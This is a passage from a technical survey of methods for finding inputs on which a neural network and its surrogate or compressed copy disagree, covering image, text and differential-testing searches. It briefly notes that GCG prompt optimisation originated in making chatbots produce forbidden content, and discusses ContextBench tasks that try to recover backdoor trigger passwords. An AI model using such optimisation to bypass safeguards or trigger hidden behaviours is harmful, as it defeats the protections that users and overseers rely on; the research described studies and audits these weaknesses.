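A generated image can only suggest that real images of the same kind cause a disagreement. To test this for CLIP, Augustin and colleagues described each error in words, such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table", and searched for matching images in LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images. They found real images that reproduced each of the four errors.

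The support is uneven, though. The collection held many suitable bridges and spoons, but few pictures that fitted the "space bar" pattern. Some real waffles also made ConvNeXt confident of a waffle iron, so the two classifiers agreed on those. The bridge error has the best evidence because it also occurs in ImageNet's own validation set, which contains the images an ImageNet classifier is supposed to handle. CLIP labels 14 per cent of the viaduct photographs in that set as steel arch bridges.

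The retrieval tool ranks images by their CLIP similarity to the query, so it favours pictures that a CLIP model matches strongly with "waffle" or "arch bridge". These pictures are more likely than average to show the error. The check shows that real examples exist, but it doesn't measure how often a user would submit one.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein later automated the step in *DASH* (2025), which looks for images that cause a vision-language model, a model that answers questions about pictures, to report an object that is absent. One version of the method first optimises synthetic images to cause this error, then uses them only as queries to find similar real images in a web collection, so the results contain no synthetic images. It keeps the real images for which the model reports the object but a separate object detector does not find it. Finally, it retrieves neighbours of these images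 to check that the error recurs, and sorts the successful images into clusters.

This seems the right approach to auditing a surrogate. The auditor would use optimised images to find a pattern, collect real inputs that fit it, and run both the network and the surrogate on those inputs. If the auditor finds no such inputs, the disagreement remains unconfirmed, although they may be rare and missing from the data searched.

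### Narrower generators: faces and digits

Stable Diffusion can generate a very wide range of images, but other researchers have run similar searches with generators limited to one kind of object. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, used a 3D model that builds a face from 398 numbers describing its shape and skin. They compared six networks with the same architecture but different training, and measured how much the networks disagreed about how dissimilar two faces are.

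Ninety people arranged pairs of faces by dissimilarity. A third saw random faces, a third saw pairs with evenly spread distances, and the rest saw faces optimised to separate the networks. Only the optimised faces produced a clear winner, a network trained to recover the generator's 398 numbers from a picture. A second optimised set gave the same result. But the paper acknowledges that this network had an advantage, because it had learned from the same generator that produced the test faces.

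To keep the faces plausible, the search had to hold each of the 398 numbers within two standard deviations of the average face. With so many numbers, this limit excludes almost every ordinary face but admits some very extreme ones. A random face from the generator breaks the limit on about 18 numbers, and only about one in 110 million satisfies it on all 398. Yet the corners of the permitted region, where every number is at its limit, lie twice as far from the average face as a typical random face does.

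Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, returned to handwritten digits, this time with a small diffusion model trained on them. Instead of optimising the starting latent, they nudged the image at each denoising step so that one classifier would report, say, a 3 and another a 7. (Part of their collection came from a related method that makes a single classifier undecided.)

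Although their generator was trained on exactly the right data, Wei and colleagues still had to filter out images that didn't look like digits. They asked people whether each of nearly 20,000 synthetic images was a digit, trained a network to predict the answers, and used its predictions both to steer the generator and to discard bad images. A new group of people then named the digit in each of 19,943 images. For nearly 80 per cent of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. For the rest, more than a fifth of the answers were some other digit, because the filter checked only whether an image looked like a digit and not which digit it looked like.

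### A distilled student and its teacher

ConfiG is the closest that latent search has come to the case of a surrogate and its source network. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a large CLIP classifier, the teacher, and a small network trained to copy the teacher's outputs, the student. The student corresponds to the surrogate, but it is no easier to interpret than the teacher.

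They deliberately trained the student on biased data. In one task, telling women from men in photographs of celebrities, the training set contained only young blond women and old men who were not blond. The student and teacher disagreed on 2,351 real test photographs, 96 per cent of which showed groups missing from the training set, such as older women. In a second task, on water birds and land birds, the missing groups made up half of the test set but 94 per cent of the disagreements.

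ConfiG looks for such cases without knowing what is missing. With $f$ for the teacher and $g$ for the student, it uses DiG-IN's machinery to minimise

$$p_g(y \mid x)^2 + \big(1 - p_f(y \mid x)\big)^2,$$

so the teacher should be sure of class $y$ and the student should reject it. The squares speed up the start of the search, when the student is often very confident and its output barely responds to changes. Each search begins from a real photograph that an editing step has already pushed towards the opposite class. One result was a young blond man whom the student classified as a woman.

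Popp and colleagues then trained new students on a mixture of real and generated images. The table gives the students' percentage accuracy on real test images. For faces and birds, this is accuracy on the worst group. The third task, recognising sports in unfamiliar places, has only an overall figure.

| Training images | Faces | Birds | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 53.4 | 13.0 | 37.7 |
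| Real, plus class editing | 87.0 | 33.2 | 44.1 |
| Real, plus disagreement search | 71.1 | 21.6 | 39.4 |
| Real, plus both (ConfiG) | 88.2 | 39.5 | 58.7 |
| Teacher, for comparison | 91.9 | 93.8 | 95.7 |

The gains occur on real photographs, so the generated disagreements must be related to real ones. But on faces, the editing step accounts for nearly all of the gain, and adding the search changes the result by less than the variation between training runs. The search matters more for birds and sports, where the improved student still falls far short of the teacher. These results don't show what share of the generated images contain a disagreement that would also occur on a similar real photograph.

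Nobody appears to have published a latent search for disagreements between a pruned network (one with some of its weights deleted) and its original, or between an interpretable surrogate and its source. DiG-IN needs gradients from both models, and some surrogates don't have usable ones. A decision tree's output, for example, is flat except where it jumps, so one would have to search by trial and error. A network with transcoders in place of some layers, however, has usable gradients.

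Generated images may also exaggerate the disagreement. *Generated Images Are Easier to Forget* (2026) reports that pruning an image network changes its internal features more on generated images than on natural ones. The proof assumes that generated images are more sensitive to pruning, and the paper uses the resulting gap to detect fakes. If surrogates behave like pruned networks, part of any disagreement on a generated image arises only because the image is generated. An auditor could estimate that part by measuring how much the two models disagree on real photographs and on the generator's ordinary output, before optimising any images for disagreement.

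### What the generator leaves out and what it adds

A search can find only inputs that its generator can produce. Augustin and colleagues give an example from a related task, editing a photograph so that a classifier changes its answer. The target class was the Clumber, a breed of spaniel, but Stable Diffusion did not associate the word with dogs and generated a person, which the optimisation could not correct. A search for disagreements would probably have missed any involving Clumbers for the same reason.

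The search probably also misses disagreements that depend on fine detail. Stable Diffusion's decoder produces the fine texture of every image the search tries, and averaging over noisy crops weakens any signal at that scale. Golan and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves. A search of this kind could easily miss the classifier's reliance on those traces, which is the most important fact about it.

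The generator can also introduce artefacts. It was trained on random latents and encodings of real captions, whereas an optimised conditioning vector need not encode any sentence and can differ at every step. Hard optimisation may therefore give the generator inputs unlike those it was trained on. Some of DiG-IN's images have the malformed hands and feet typical of Stable Diffusion. In the paper's user study, people rated 76 per cent of the edited photographs as realistic, but the study did not include the disagreement images.

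A natural look does not guarantee a meaningful change either. *Latent Magic* (2023) altered photographs in the compressed space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The altered images fooled classifiers about as often as images with directly altered pixels, and the changes were harder to see. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that it can be difficult to tell whether an optimised image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's idea of an image or an artefact of the optimisation. Repeating the search with another generator would help to distinguish these possibilities, and Golan, Guo and colleagues planned to do so for faces.

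The generator itself might be able to score how realistic its pictures are. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested this on 25 image and video generators, using each model's prediction error as a stand-in for improbability. The error of a single image was a poor guide to naturalness, because it depends heavily on how complex the scene is. Deleting an object's shadow can even lower the error while making the scene less natural. Comparing two versions of one image worked better. When Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouth in a face, or mirrored the shadows in a scene, the increase in error tracked the drop in people's ratings, with correlations of up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes. A search might therefore do better to compare each optimised picture with its own starting picture than to apply one error threshold to all of them. However,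 Fukiage's edits kept nearly all of the image's content, and an optimiser may change much more.

Finally, "realistic" here means common in the generator's training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on web images, which include posters, paintings and screenshots, so a picture with the words "space bar" among the stars is unremarkable in that sense. But it is hardly realistic for a claim about a classifier that sorts holiday photographs. A generator trained only on the classifier's own data would avoid such pictures, but it could also miss realistic ones. The celebrity student's training set had 500 photographs, none of a young blond man. A generator trained only on those photographs would have been unlikely to produce one. ConfiG could do so because Stable Diffusion had been trained on images of a much wider range of people.

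## Fluent text on which two language models diverge

Searching text is harder than searching images. An optimiser can follow a gradient by making a pixel slightly brighter, but it can only change a token by replacing it with a different one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $2 \times 10^{56}$ possible 12-token prompts, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Gradients still help to choose which swaps to try. A language model looks up each token in a matrix to get its embedding, the list of numbers that the first layer receives. This is equivalent to multiplying the matrix by a list that has a 1 at the token's position and zeros elsewhere, so one can compute how the output would change if that 1 shrank slightly and another entry grew. A single backward pass estimates this change for every possible swap at every position.

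The estimate is rough because it describes the effect of a change much smaller than a swap. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) tested it in *ADAPT* on prompts optimised to activate sparse autoencoder features. Swaps with the highest estimated gains were hardly more likely than others to raise the activation, but they produced a disproportionate share of the large gains.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method first used to make chatbots produce forbidden content, repeats this kind of swap many times. The result is usually a jumble of languages, punctuation and word fragments, because nearly all token sequences are gibberish and the objective does not favour the few that are not.

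### Controversial sentence pairs

One remedy is to require that at least one language model still assigns the text a high probability. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, which extended controversial stimuli from images to sentences. They compared nine language models: two tables of word-sequence frequencies, two recurrent networks (an older design that reads one word at a time) and five transformers, including GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. A pair of eight-word sentences was controversial if two of the models ranked the sentences' probabilities in opposite orders.

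When Golan and colleagues paired Reddit sentences at random, the models tended to assign higher probability to the same sentence in each pair. The researchers then searched a collection of real sentences for controversial pairs, in which each sentence had an above-median probability under one model and as low a rank as possible under the other.

They also wrote synthetic sentences by optimisation. Starting from a natural sentence $n$, the search looked for a sentence $s$ that solves

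$$\min_s \; \log p_{\text{reject}}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p_{\text{accept}}(s) \ge \log p_{\text{accept}}(n).$$

The search started from a natural sentence and replaced one word at a time, choosing from a list of 29,157 words, to lower the probability one model gave the sentence without lowering the other's below its starting value. It stopped after eight failed attempts in a row. From "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" it reached "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which GPT-2 scored as less probable than the original and ELECTRA did not. When ELECTRA's probability had to fall instead, the search reached "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

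A hundred native English speakers then chose the sentence in each pair that they would be more likely to encounter. Ten people saw each pair, and how often they agreed depended on how the pair was made:

| Sentences compared | Pairs on which at least nine of ten people agreed |
|---|---|
| Two natural, paired at random | 52.2% |
| Two natural, chosen to be controversial | 36.6% |
| One natural, one synthetic | 67.6% |
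| Two synthetic | 60.0% |

On random pairs, the models predicted people's choices about equally well. On controversial natural pairs, six of the nine models did significantly worse than a prediction based on other people's choices. On pairs of synthetic sentences, every model except GPT-2 did significantly worse than that prediction, and the three weakest did worse than chance.

Comparing natural with synthetic sentences matters most for a restricted search, because the search uses the accepting model to enforce a fluency threshold. Every synthetic sentence passed this threshold, but people systematically preferred the natural originals, even when the accepting model was one of the strongest. The search had therefore found sentences that the model overrated. For example, GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" about 40 billion times the probability of "You can reach his stories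 on an instant". RoBERTa scored the second sentence higher, and all ten people preferred it.

Golan and colleagues compared language models with one another and with people, but their method would also suit a surrogate that assigns probabilities to text. An auditor could use the network as the accepting model and the surrogate as the rejecting one. People would still have to judge whether the resulting sentences were realistic.

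### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

A search can use a fluency penalty instead of a threshold. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) added such a penalty to GCG to find readable prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron or other internal feature. The resulting method is called evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO).

The penalty is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average surprise of its tokens to a language model. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens,

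$$H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Perplexity is $e^{H}$. If $a(t)$ is the feature's activation, the search maximises $a(t) - \lambda H(t)$, where $\lambda$ is the fluency weight. The right weight varies from feature to feature, so EPO uses eight at once, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, one for each weight.
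2. For each prompt, use the gradient to list the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token swapped for a token on the list.
4. Run all 256 copies and record their activation and cross-entropy.
5. For each weight, keep the copy with the best combined score, even if it descends from another weight's prompt.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt and continue from that one, to escape dead ends.

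The result is a trade-off curve, a set of prompts in which a higher activation comes only with a higher cross-entropy. In one test, Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts after which the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia would predict the word "dog". Prompts containing "dog" itself were not allowed. The score was the gap between the model's raw score for "dog" and its raw score for the best alternative, so "dog" is the top prediction wherever the gap is positive. Four points on the curve were:

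| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Gap in favour of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 4.3 | −1.58 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 5.3 | 3.24 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 8.8 | 4.57 |

For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat anything below 6 as reasonably normal. The third prompt falls below 6 although few people would type it, so the limit is probably too high for a claim about realistic inputs.

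Results also vary widely between runs. In 60 runs on one neuron, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. A single run that finds only low activations is therefore weak evidence that no prompt produces higher ones.

Most of EPO's advantage over real text came from its less fluent prompts. In an experiment with random directions in Pythia's activation space, EPO reached much higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. When Thompson and colleagues counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan reached slightly higher values.

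### From activation to disagreement

EPO's objective need not be an activation. Any score will do if one can trace its gradient back to the tokens, and it may come from a different model than the one that scores fluency, as long as both split text into the same tokens. A replacement model normally keeps the network's tokens. One can therefore replace $a(t)$ with the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

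$$\text{KL}\big(P_f(\cdot \mid t)\,\|\,P_g(\cdot \mid t)\big) - \lambda H(t),$$

where $f$ is the network and $g$ the surrogate. The six steps stay the same, but each candidate must now go through both models. The KL divergence may also need rescaling, because Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for a target of roughly the same size as the cross-entropy. This score covers only the token after the prompt. Averaging over every position would cover more, but it would dilute a large disagreement at one of them.

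Apparently no one has published a search of this kind on a replacement model. The closest method is *MATE-KD* (Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh, 2021), which trains a small student language model to copy a larger teacher. The student serves as the surrogate, as in ConfiG. In one experiment, the teacher had 24 layers and the student had six.

MATE-KD hides each token of a real training sentence with probability 0.3. A third language model fills the gaps and is trained to maximise the KL divergence between teacher and student. The student then learns from both the original and altered sentences. Rashid and colleagues keep most of each sentence because text written from scratch would be less realistic and could fall outside what the teacher was trained on.

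On a standard set of language tasks, the student averaged 82.6 with this method, 80.8 with ordinary copying and 81.1 when the extra sentences were made by swapping random words for similar ones. These gains were measured on real sentences, as ConfiG's were on real photographs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of maximising disagreement, because a language model that fills gaps in context may also write better sentences than word-by-word swapping does.

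MATE-KD limits how many tokens may change, but its objective has no fluency penalty. *Teacher Guided Training* (2022) argues that the gap-filling model can therefore drift from the real data as it learns to cause disagreement. That paper's method instead keeps the generator fixed and makes small changes to its internal representation.

### Choosing a point on the curve

Suppose a search with the KL objective returns two prompts. Prompt A has a divergence of 6.0 nats and a cross-entropy of 9.0 per token. Prompt B has a divergence of 1.5 and a cross-entropy of 3.5. Their scores are equal when

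$$6.0 - 9.0\lambda = 1.5 - 3.5\lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{4.5}{5.5} \approx 0.82.$$

A wins below that weight and B wins above it. An auditor who reported only the winner would describe a huge disagreement on gibberish if $\lambda = 0.8$, but a smaller one on normal text if $\lambda = 0.9$.

B is probably the more important find. If the network gives its preferred next token a probability of 0.9, a divergence of 1.5 means that the surrogate gives it only about 0.13 (treating all other tokens as one). That is a serious error on a prompt whose cross-entropy is slightly below the Pile's average, whereas A's cross-entropy is nearly five standard deviations above that average.

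Even eight weights can miss useful prompts. If we add prompt C, with a divergence of 3.0 and a cross-entropy of 5.0, and prompt D, with a divergence of 2.0 and a cross-entropy of 4.5, then A wins for weights below 0.75, C wins between 0.75 and 1.0, and B wins above 1.0. D does not win at any weight. But if the auditor accepts only prompts with a cross-entropy of 4.8 or less, one standard deviation above the Pile's average, D has the largest divergence of the prompts that qualify.

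The auditor should therefore save every prompt that the search evaluates and report the largest divergence found below each cross-entropy limit, so that readers can apply their own limit. This requires no further model runs, because the search has already computed the divergence and cross-entropy of each prompt.

### How well fluent search works

Two studies test prompt searches on many targets. Most of these targets are features of sparse autoencoders, and none are disagreements between models. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) contains 715 tasks. Of these, 205 require activating a chosen feature, and 500 require rewriting a sentence in a short story so that the model's next word changes. The last ten involve models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained the model to show only when a trigger appears.

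Graham and colleagues count only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which they say matches human writing. In this range, EPO activated features more strongly than the best examples from a text collection in 95 per cent of cases, and more strongly than prompts written by the chatbot GPT-4o in 97 per cent. Real text did slightly better in the scan of the Pile, but the targets there were different, and a limit of 9 admits much stranger text than a limit of 6.

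Two changes to EPO helped somewhat. One periodically asks GPT-4o for new variations on the current prompts, and it beat plain EPO on 57 per cent of features. The other freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second language model rewrite most of the rest, and it beat plain EPO on 60 per cent. Both can change several tokens at once, which matters because swapping one token in the middle of a phrase often makes the phrase worse until a second token is swapped too.

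GPT-4o did best on the story tasks. EPO sometimes met the target in unintended ways. In one story about a politician's healthcare plan, EPO had to make the model predict "rash" after "found it to be". It inserted a nearly meaningless sentence about shingles and fever, so the model predicted the skin condition. A disagreement search could take similar shortcuts, so someone has to read the prompts it returns.

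The backdoor tasks show a more serious weakness. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 2.5 per cent for GCG, and neither ever recovered a password of two or three tokens. The model's output gives the search no signal until the whole password is in place. If a surrogate failed to reproduce such a backdoor, a KL search would probably miss the failure for the same reason. When Graham and colleagues aimed EPO at an internal direction that tracked the trigger of another backdoor, it produced the hidden behaviour nearly every time, but they needed examples of the trigger to find that direction.

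Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency is worth pursuing. Their method, ADAPT, first builds several separate groups of prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then improves the prompts using both gradient-guided swaps and high-probability tokens, while gradually raising a fluency penalty. Across 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 per cent and than EPO on 79 per cent.

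In this comparison EPO beat GCG on only 37 per cent of features, but on 92 per cent in ContextBench. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. ContextBench excluded most of GCG's output as unreadable, while Cardoso and colleagues ranked methods by activation regardless of fluency. They also used GCG to improve six prompts independently, whereas EPO's prompts tend to become minor variations on one another.

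They then added fluency penalties of different weights to GCG. Heavier penalties led to lower activations. Three raters found the prompts produced with a weight of 1.0 no easier to interpret than those produced without a penalty. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that fluency matters less for understanding a feature than people have assumed, since prompts that activated a feature strongly usually contained a recognisable pattern anyway. But a prompt can contain a recognisable pattern and still be unrealistic, so testing a claim that a surrogate is faithful on ordinary use requires restricting the search to realistic prompts, even if that makes the search less effective.

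### Searching real prompts instead

The alternative is to write no new prompts and look for the worst cases among real ones. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried this on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, had one version answer them and ran both versions on the answers. At each token they computed

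$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{KL}}{H_1 + H_2},$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two predictions, a measure of how uncertain each model is. At the tokens with the highest scores, they sampled 20 short continuations from each version and asked another language model to describe the differences.

Most differences were in formatting or minor wording. At one token, all 20 continuations from one version put an equation on its own line, while all 20 from the other kept it within the text. At another token, one version used headings and the other used bold type. The method found real disagreements, but not ones that would matter in a safety review.

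The scoring formula probably contributed to this, because it divides the KL divergence by the entropies. If each version gives a different formatting symbol a probability of 99.9 per cent, the divergence is about 6.9 nats and the entropies are tiny, so the score is about 436. If one version gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the other gives the reverse, the divergence is about 0.34 nats and the score is only 0.28. The divergences differ by a factor of about 20, but the scores differ by a factor of about 1,600. A surrogate might also produce a different kind of list, since its errors come from imperfect reconstruction and not from retraining in a new house style.

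Real prompts can also fail to reveal a known difference between two models. Kempf and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. The assumption appeared in answers to questions like what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to elicit it, and on those the trained model made the assumption no more often than the original model. They found the same with 513 prompts picked from nearly 20,000.

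A search that rewrites prompts might find the wedding question, but only if it scores the whole answer, because both models may predict the same next token.

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used a much larger pool, about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. They grouped words by context and by how well each of two models predicted them, then kept the groups where the models' performance consistently differed. For example, larger models were better at archaic spelling and dialect. Applying this method to a network and its surrogate could show which kinds of real text the surrogate handles badly, including kinds too rare to affect an average.

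### Whose model scores fluency

Cross-entropy often tracks human judgement of fluency well. Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between people's fluency ratings and negated cross-entropy. The score becomes less reliable when a search optimises against it, as the antelope sentence shows, and the result also depends on which model computes it.

In *Model-diff*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the small and medium versions of GPT-2. They sampled 25-token texts that the small model scored as fairly probable, scored them with the medium model, then repeated this with the models swapped. In both directions, the second model assigned a lower probability than the first to about 98 per cent or more of the texts. This is partly a selection effect, since texts picked for a high score from one model will include many that it overrates. When people rated some of the texts on which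 the models disagreed, from 0 for bad to 1 for good, the averages were only 0.56 and 0.58.

An auditor can score fluency with the network, the surrogate, or a separate model. If the network scores fluency, the search avoids realistic text to which the network gives a low probability, and it may settle on nonsense to which the network gives too high a probability. Using the surrogate has the same drawbacks, and it also steers the search away from text whose probability the surrogate underestimates, which is a failure the audit should find. A separate model avoids these problems, and Thompson and colleagues found that larger scoring models gave more understandable prompts.

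The kind of training a model received also affects its cross-entropy on a text. On the text that Tjuatja and Neubig used, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.9 per word and its chat version 13.9, so the chat version's cross-entropy was about 0.34 nats per word higher. A cross-entropy limit is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the model used to compute it.

Very low scores can be misleading too, because repetition is easy to predict. If the first token of a 12-token prompt contributes 10 nats and each repeat contributes 0.1, the average is about 0.9, far below that of ordinary writing. A strong fluency penalty can therefore push a search towards one word repeated over and over. For this reason, Liu and colleagues exclude texts with very low scores, and ContextBench sets a lower limit of 3.

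Some realistic text is bound to score badly. Server logs contain random identifiers, often in hexadecimal, which has 16 possible digits. A token that covers three random digits has 4,096 equally likely values, so no model can get its average loss on such tokens below $\ln 4096 \approx 8.3$ nats. People paste such logs into coding assistants every day, yet a limit of 6 would exclude any passage made up mostly of identifiers. Code can have a milder version of this problem. Liu and colleagues give the invented example of "i=i+1", which is normal in code but would be a false equation to a model trained on mathematics. An ordinary sentence in a rarely written language may also score as unnatural because the scoring model was trained on little text in that language.

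A larger scoring model would help with dialect and rare languages, but not with random identifiers. For those, the auditor could use real samples to set a separate limit for each kind of text, so that logs are compared with other logs and Welsh with other Welsh text. Fukiage similarly found that using a generator to assess an altered image works better when the image is compared with its original than when it is held to one fixed standard. Separate limits wouldn't be enough, since Golan and colleagues also compared each synthetic sentence with its natural original and people still rejected the results. The auditor would still need to read the prompts, or look for real ones that cause the same disagreement, as DASH does with images.

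## DeepXplore and its successors: disagreement under everyday changes

A search for disagreements can also start from a real input and make only changes from a list written by people, such as dimming a photograph or covering part of it. This kind of search needs no generator or fluency score. Software engineers built most of these searches to find faults in image classifiers and driving systems. Some compare a compressed network with its original, which closely resembles comparing a surrogate with the network it approximates.

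### Differential testing

Testing a program normally requires knowing the right output. Differential testing avoids this by giving the same input to two or more programs that should do the same job and treating any disagreement as a possible fault. Engineers were already testing C compilers this way when *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks. If one driving system steers left and the others steer right on the same picture, at least one of them is probably wrong, and finding this disagreement doesn't require anyone to label the picture.

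The method cannot detect a mistake that all the models share. This matters little when testing whether a surrogate matches its network, because the two still match when they make the same mistake.

DeepXplore searches in four steps:

1. Take a real input $x$ that every network puts in the same class $c$, and pick one network $F_j$ at random.
2. Compute the direction in which changing $x$ would most increase the objective below.
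3. Adjust that direction so that it makes only a permitted change, and take a step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $F_j$ gives a different answer from the rest.

The objective is

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x),$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The first term keeps the other networks on their original answer while the second pushes $F_j$ off it. The third raises neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. Pei and colleagues modelled it on the share of a program's lines that its tests have run. In three trials on handwritten digits, the coverage term made the disagreements more varied but 10 to 14 per cent fewer.

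With one network $f$ and one surrogate $g$, the first two terms become $f(x)[c] - \lambda_1\, g(x)[c]$. The search is then for a change that alters the surrogate's answer but not the network's. Swapping $f$ and $g$ finds changes that alter only the network's answer.

Nobody seems to have searched for a single transformation that makes the surrogate and the network disagree on many inputs, such as an amount of dimming that changes the surrogate's answer on half of all photographs but hardly ever changes the network's. Finding one would be more useful than finding separate images because it would describe a whole class of failures. An auditor could check the dimming example on real photographs taken in poor light.

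### What DeepXplore changed and found

DeepXplore allowed three kinds of change to pictures. It could brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, alter one small rectangle as if something blocked the lens, or add several tiny black patches to imitate dirt. For Android apps, it could add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components, but not remove any, so that the app would still work.

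Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five kinds of data, starting from 2,000 real inputs per network. For pictures, these counts come from lighting changes alone:

| Data | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Driving scenes | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
| Android apps | 2,000 |

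In one driving scene, a network correctly turned left when given the original picture but turned right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker copy. The networks are long outdated, so the counts are mainly of historical interest.

Pei and colleagues also retrained a small digit classifier with slight differences and counted the steps DeepXplore needed to find an input on which the new and original versions disagreed. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images out of 60,000, it took 257 steps on average. When they differed by 100, it took 616, and when they differed by one image, it had found none when it stopped after 1,000 steps. So when a search finds no disagreement between a network and a very accurate surrogate, it may only have stopped too early.

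If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, there are only 510 possible shifts in brightness, so an auditor can try them all instead of searching. If none causes a disagreement, none exists for that picture and that kind of change, which is a much stronger result than searches usually give. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that even tests guided by a model of the data, which find more meaningful faults, can't guarantee safety.

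### Compressed networks and their originals

Developers compress networks to run them on phones and other small devices. They may prune a network, distil it into a smaller one, or quantise it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. They usually check whether accuracy has dropped, but this can miss many disagreements between the original and the compressed network. *TensorFuzz* (2018) compared a 32-bit digit classifier with its 16-bit copy and found no disagreements on the test set. A guided search then made small changes to the digits and found disagreements starting from 70 per cent of the examples tried, while random changes produced none.

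Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced DFLARE, a faster tool for finding images on which a network and its compressed version disagree, in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*. It uses only the two models' outputs, because a network with whole-number weights has no gradient to follow. It could therefore also test a decision tree, for which DiG-IN's gradient search would not work.

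DFLARE starts from a picture on which the two models agree. In each round it adds noise, changes random pixels or blurs the picture, then runs both models on the result. It stops if their answers differ. Otherwise it keeps the new picture if its score is at least as high as the best so far:

$$H(x) = \frac{|p_f(x) - p_g(x)|}{0.001} + O(x).$$

Here $p_f(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are the two models' confidence in their shared answer, and $O(x)$ is 1 if this pair of outputs is unlike any seen earlier in the search and 0 otherwise. A new pair of outputs counts for only as much as a 0.001 rise in the confidence gap. Yet without $O(x)$, average success fell from 100 to 83 per cent, and to about 40 per cent for two of the digit classifiers. Presumably an 8-bit copy is so close to its original on a clear digit that the confidence gap alone gives the search almost no guidance.

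Tian and colleagues ran DFLARE on 21 pairs of networks, with 500 starting pictures for each pair. It found a disagreement for every picture, after running both models about 25 times on average. An earlier tool, DiffChaser, breeds a large pool of altered pictures and needed about 3,600 runs. On ImageNet photographs, DiffChaser succeeded within three minutes 12 to 21 per cent of the time. It scores a picture by how close either model is to being undecided, which doesn't measure how much the two models differ.

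The search had a success rate of 100 per cent for every pair, so the number of runs it needed is more useful for comparing copies. Tian and colleagues made 13 copies of one network by pruning a different layer each time. The copies' accuracies ranged only from 86.24 to 86.37 per cent, but disagreements were much easier to find when the pruned layer was near the input. An auditor could also use the number of runs to rank surrogates with similar average error. The ranking would show how easily noise and blur cause a disagreement, but not how often users would encounter one.

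Many disagreements can remain after those found by a search are repaired. Tian and colleagues trained a small corrector on DFLARE's results. It fixed an average of 33 per cent of the disagreements held back for testing and introduced new ones on 4 per cent of the pictures where the models had agreed. When they ran DFLARE again on six of the repaired models, it still found a disagreement from every starting picture, though it took longer.

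Many disagreements of this kind occur on inputs where the networks are uncertain. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found that quantised networks mostly disagree with their originals on inputs about which the original was already unsure. Similarly, *zoNNscan* (Jaouen and Le Merrer, 2018) found that the 182 digits on which three separately built classifiers disagreed tended to lie in regions where each classifier was less certain. The quantisation study also found a few "extreme" disagreements, which matter far more for a safety audit. In these, the original's first choice led its second by more than 0.95 in probability, and all of them came from one 8-bit conversion tool.

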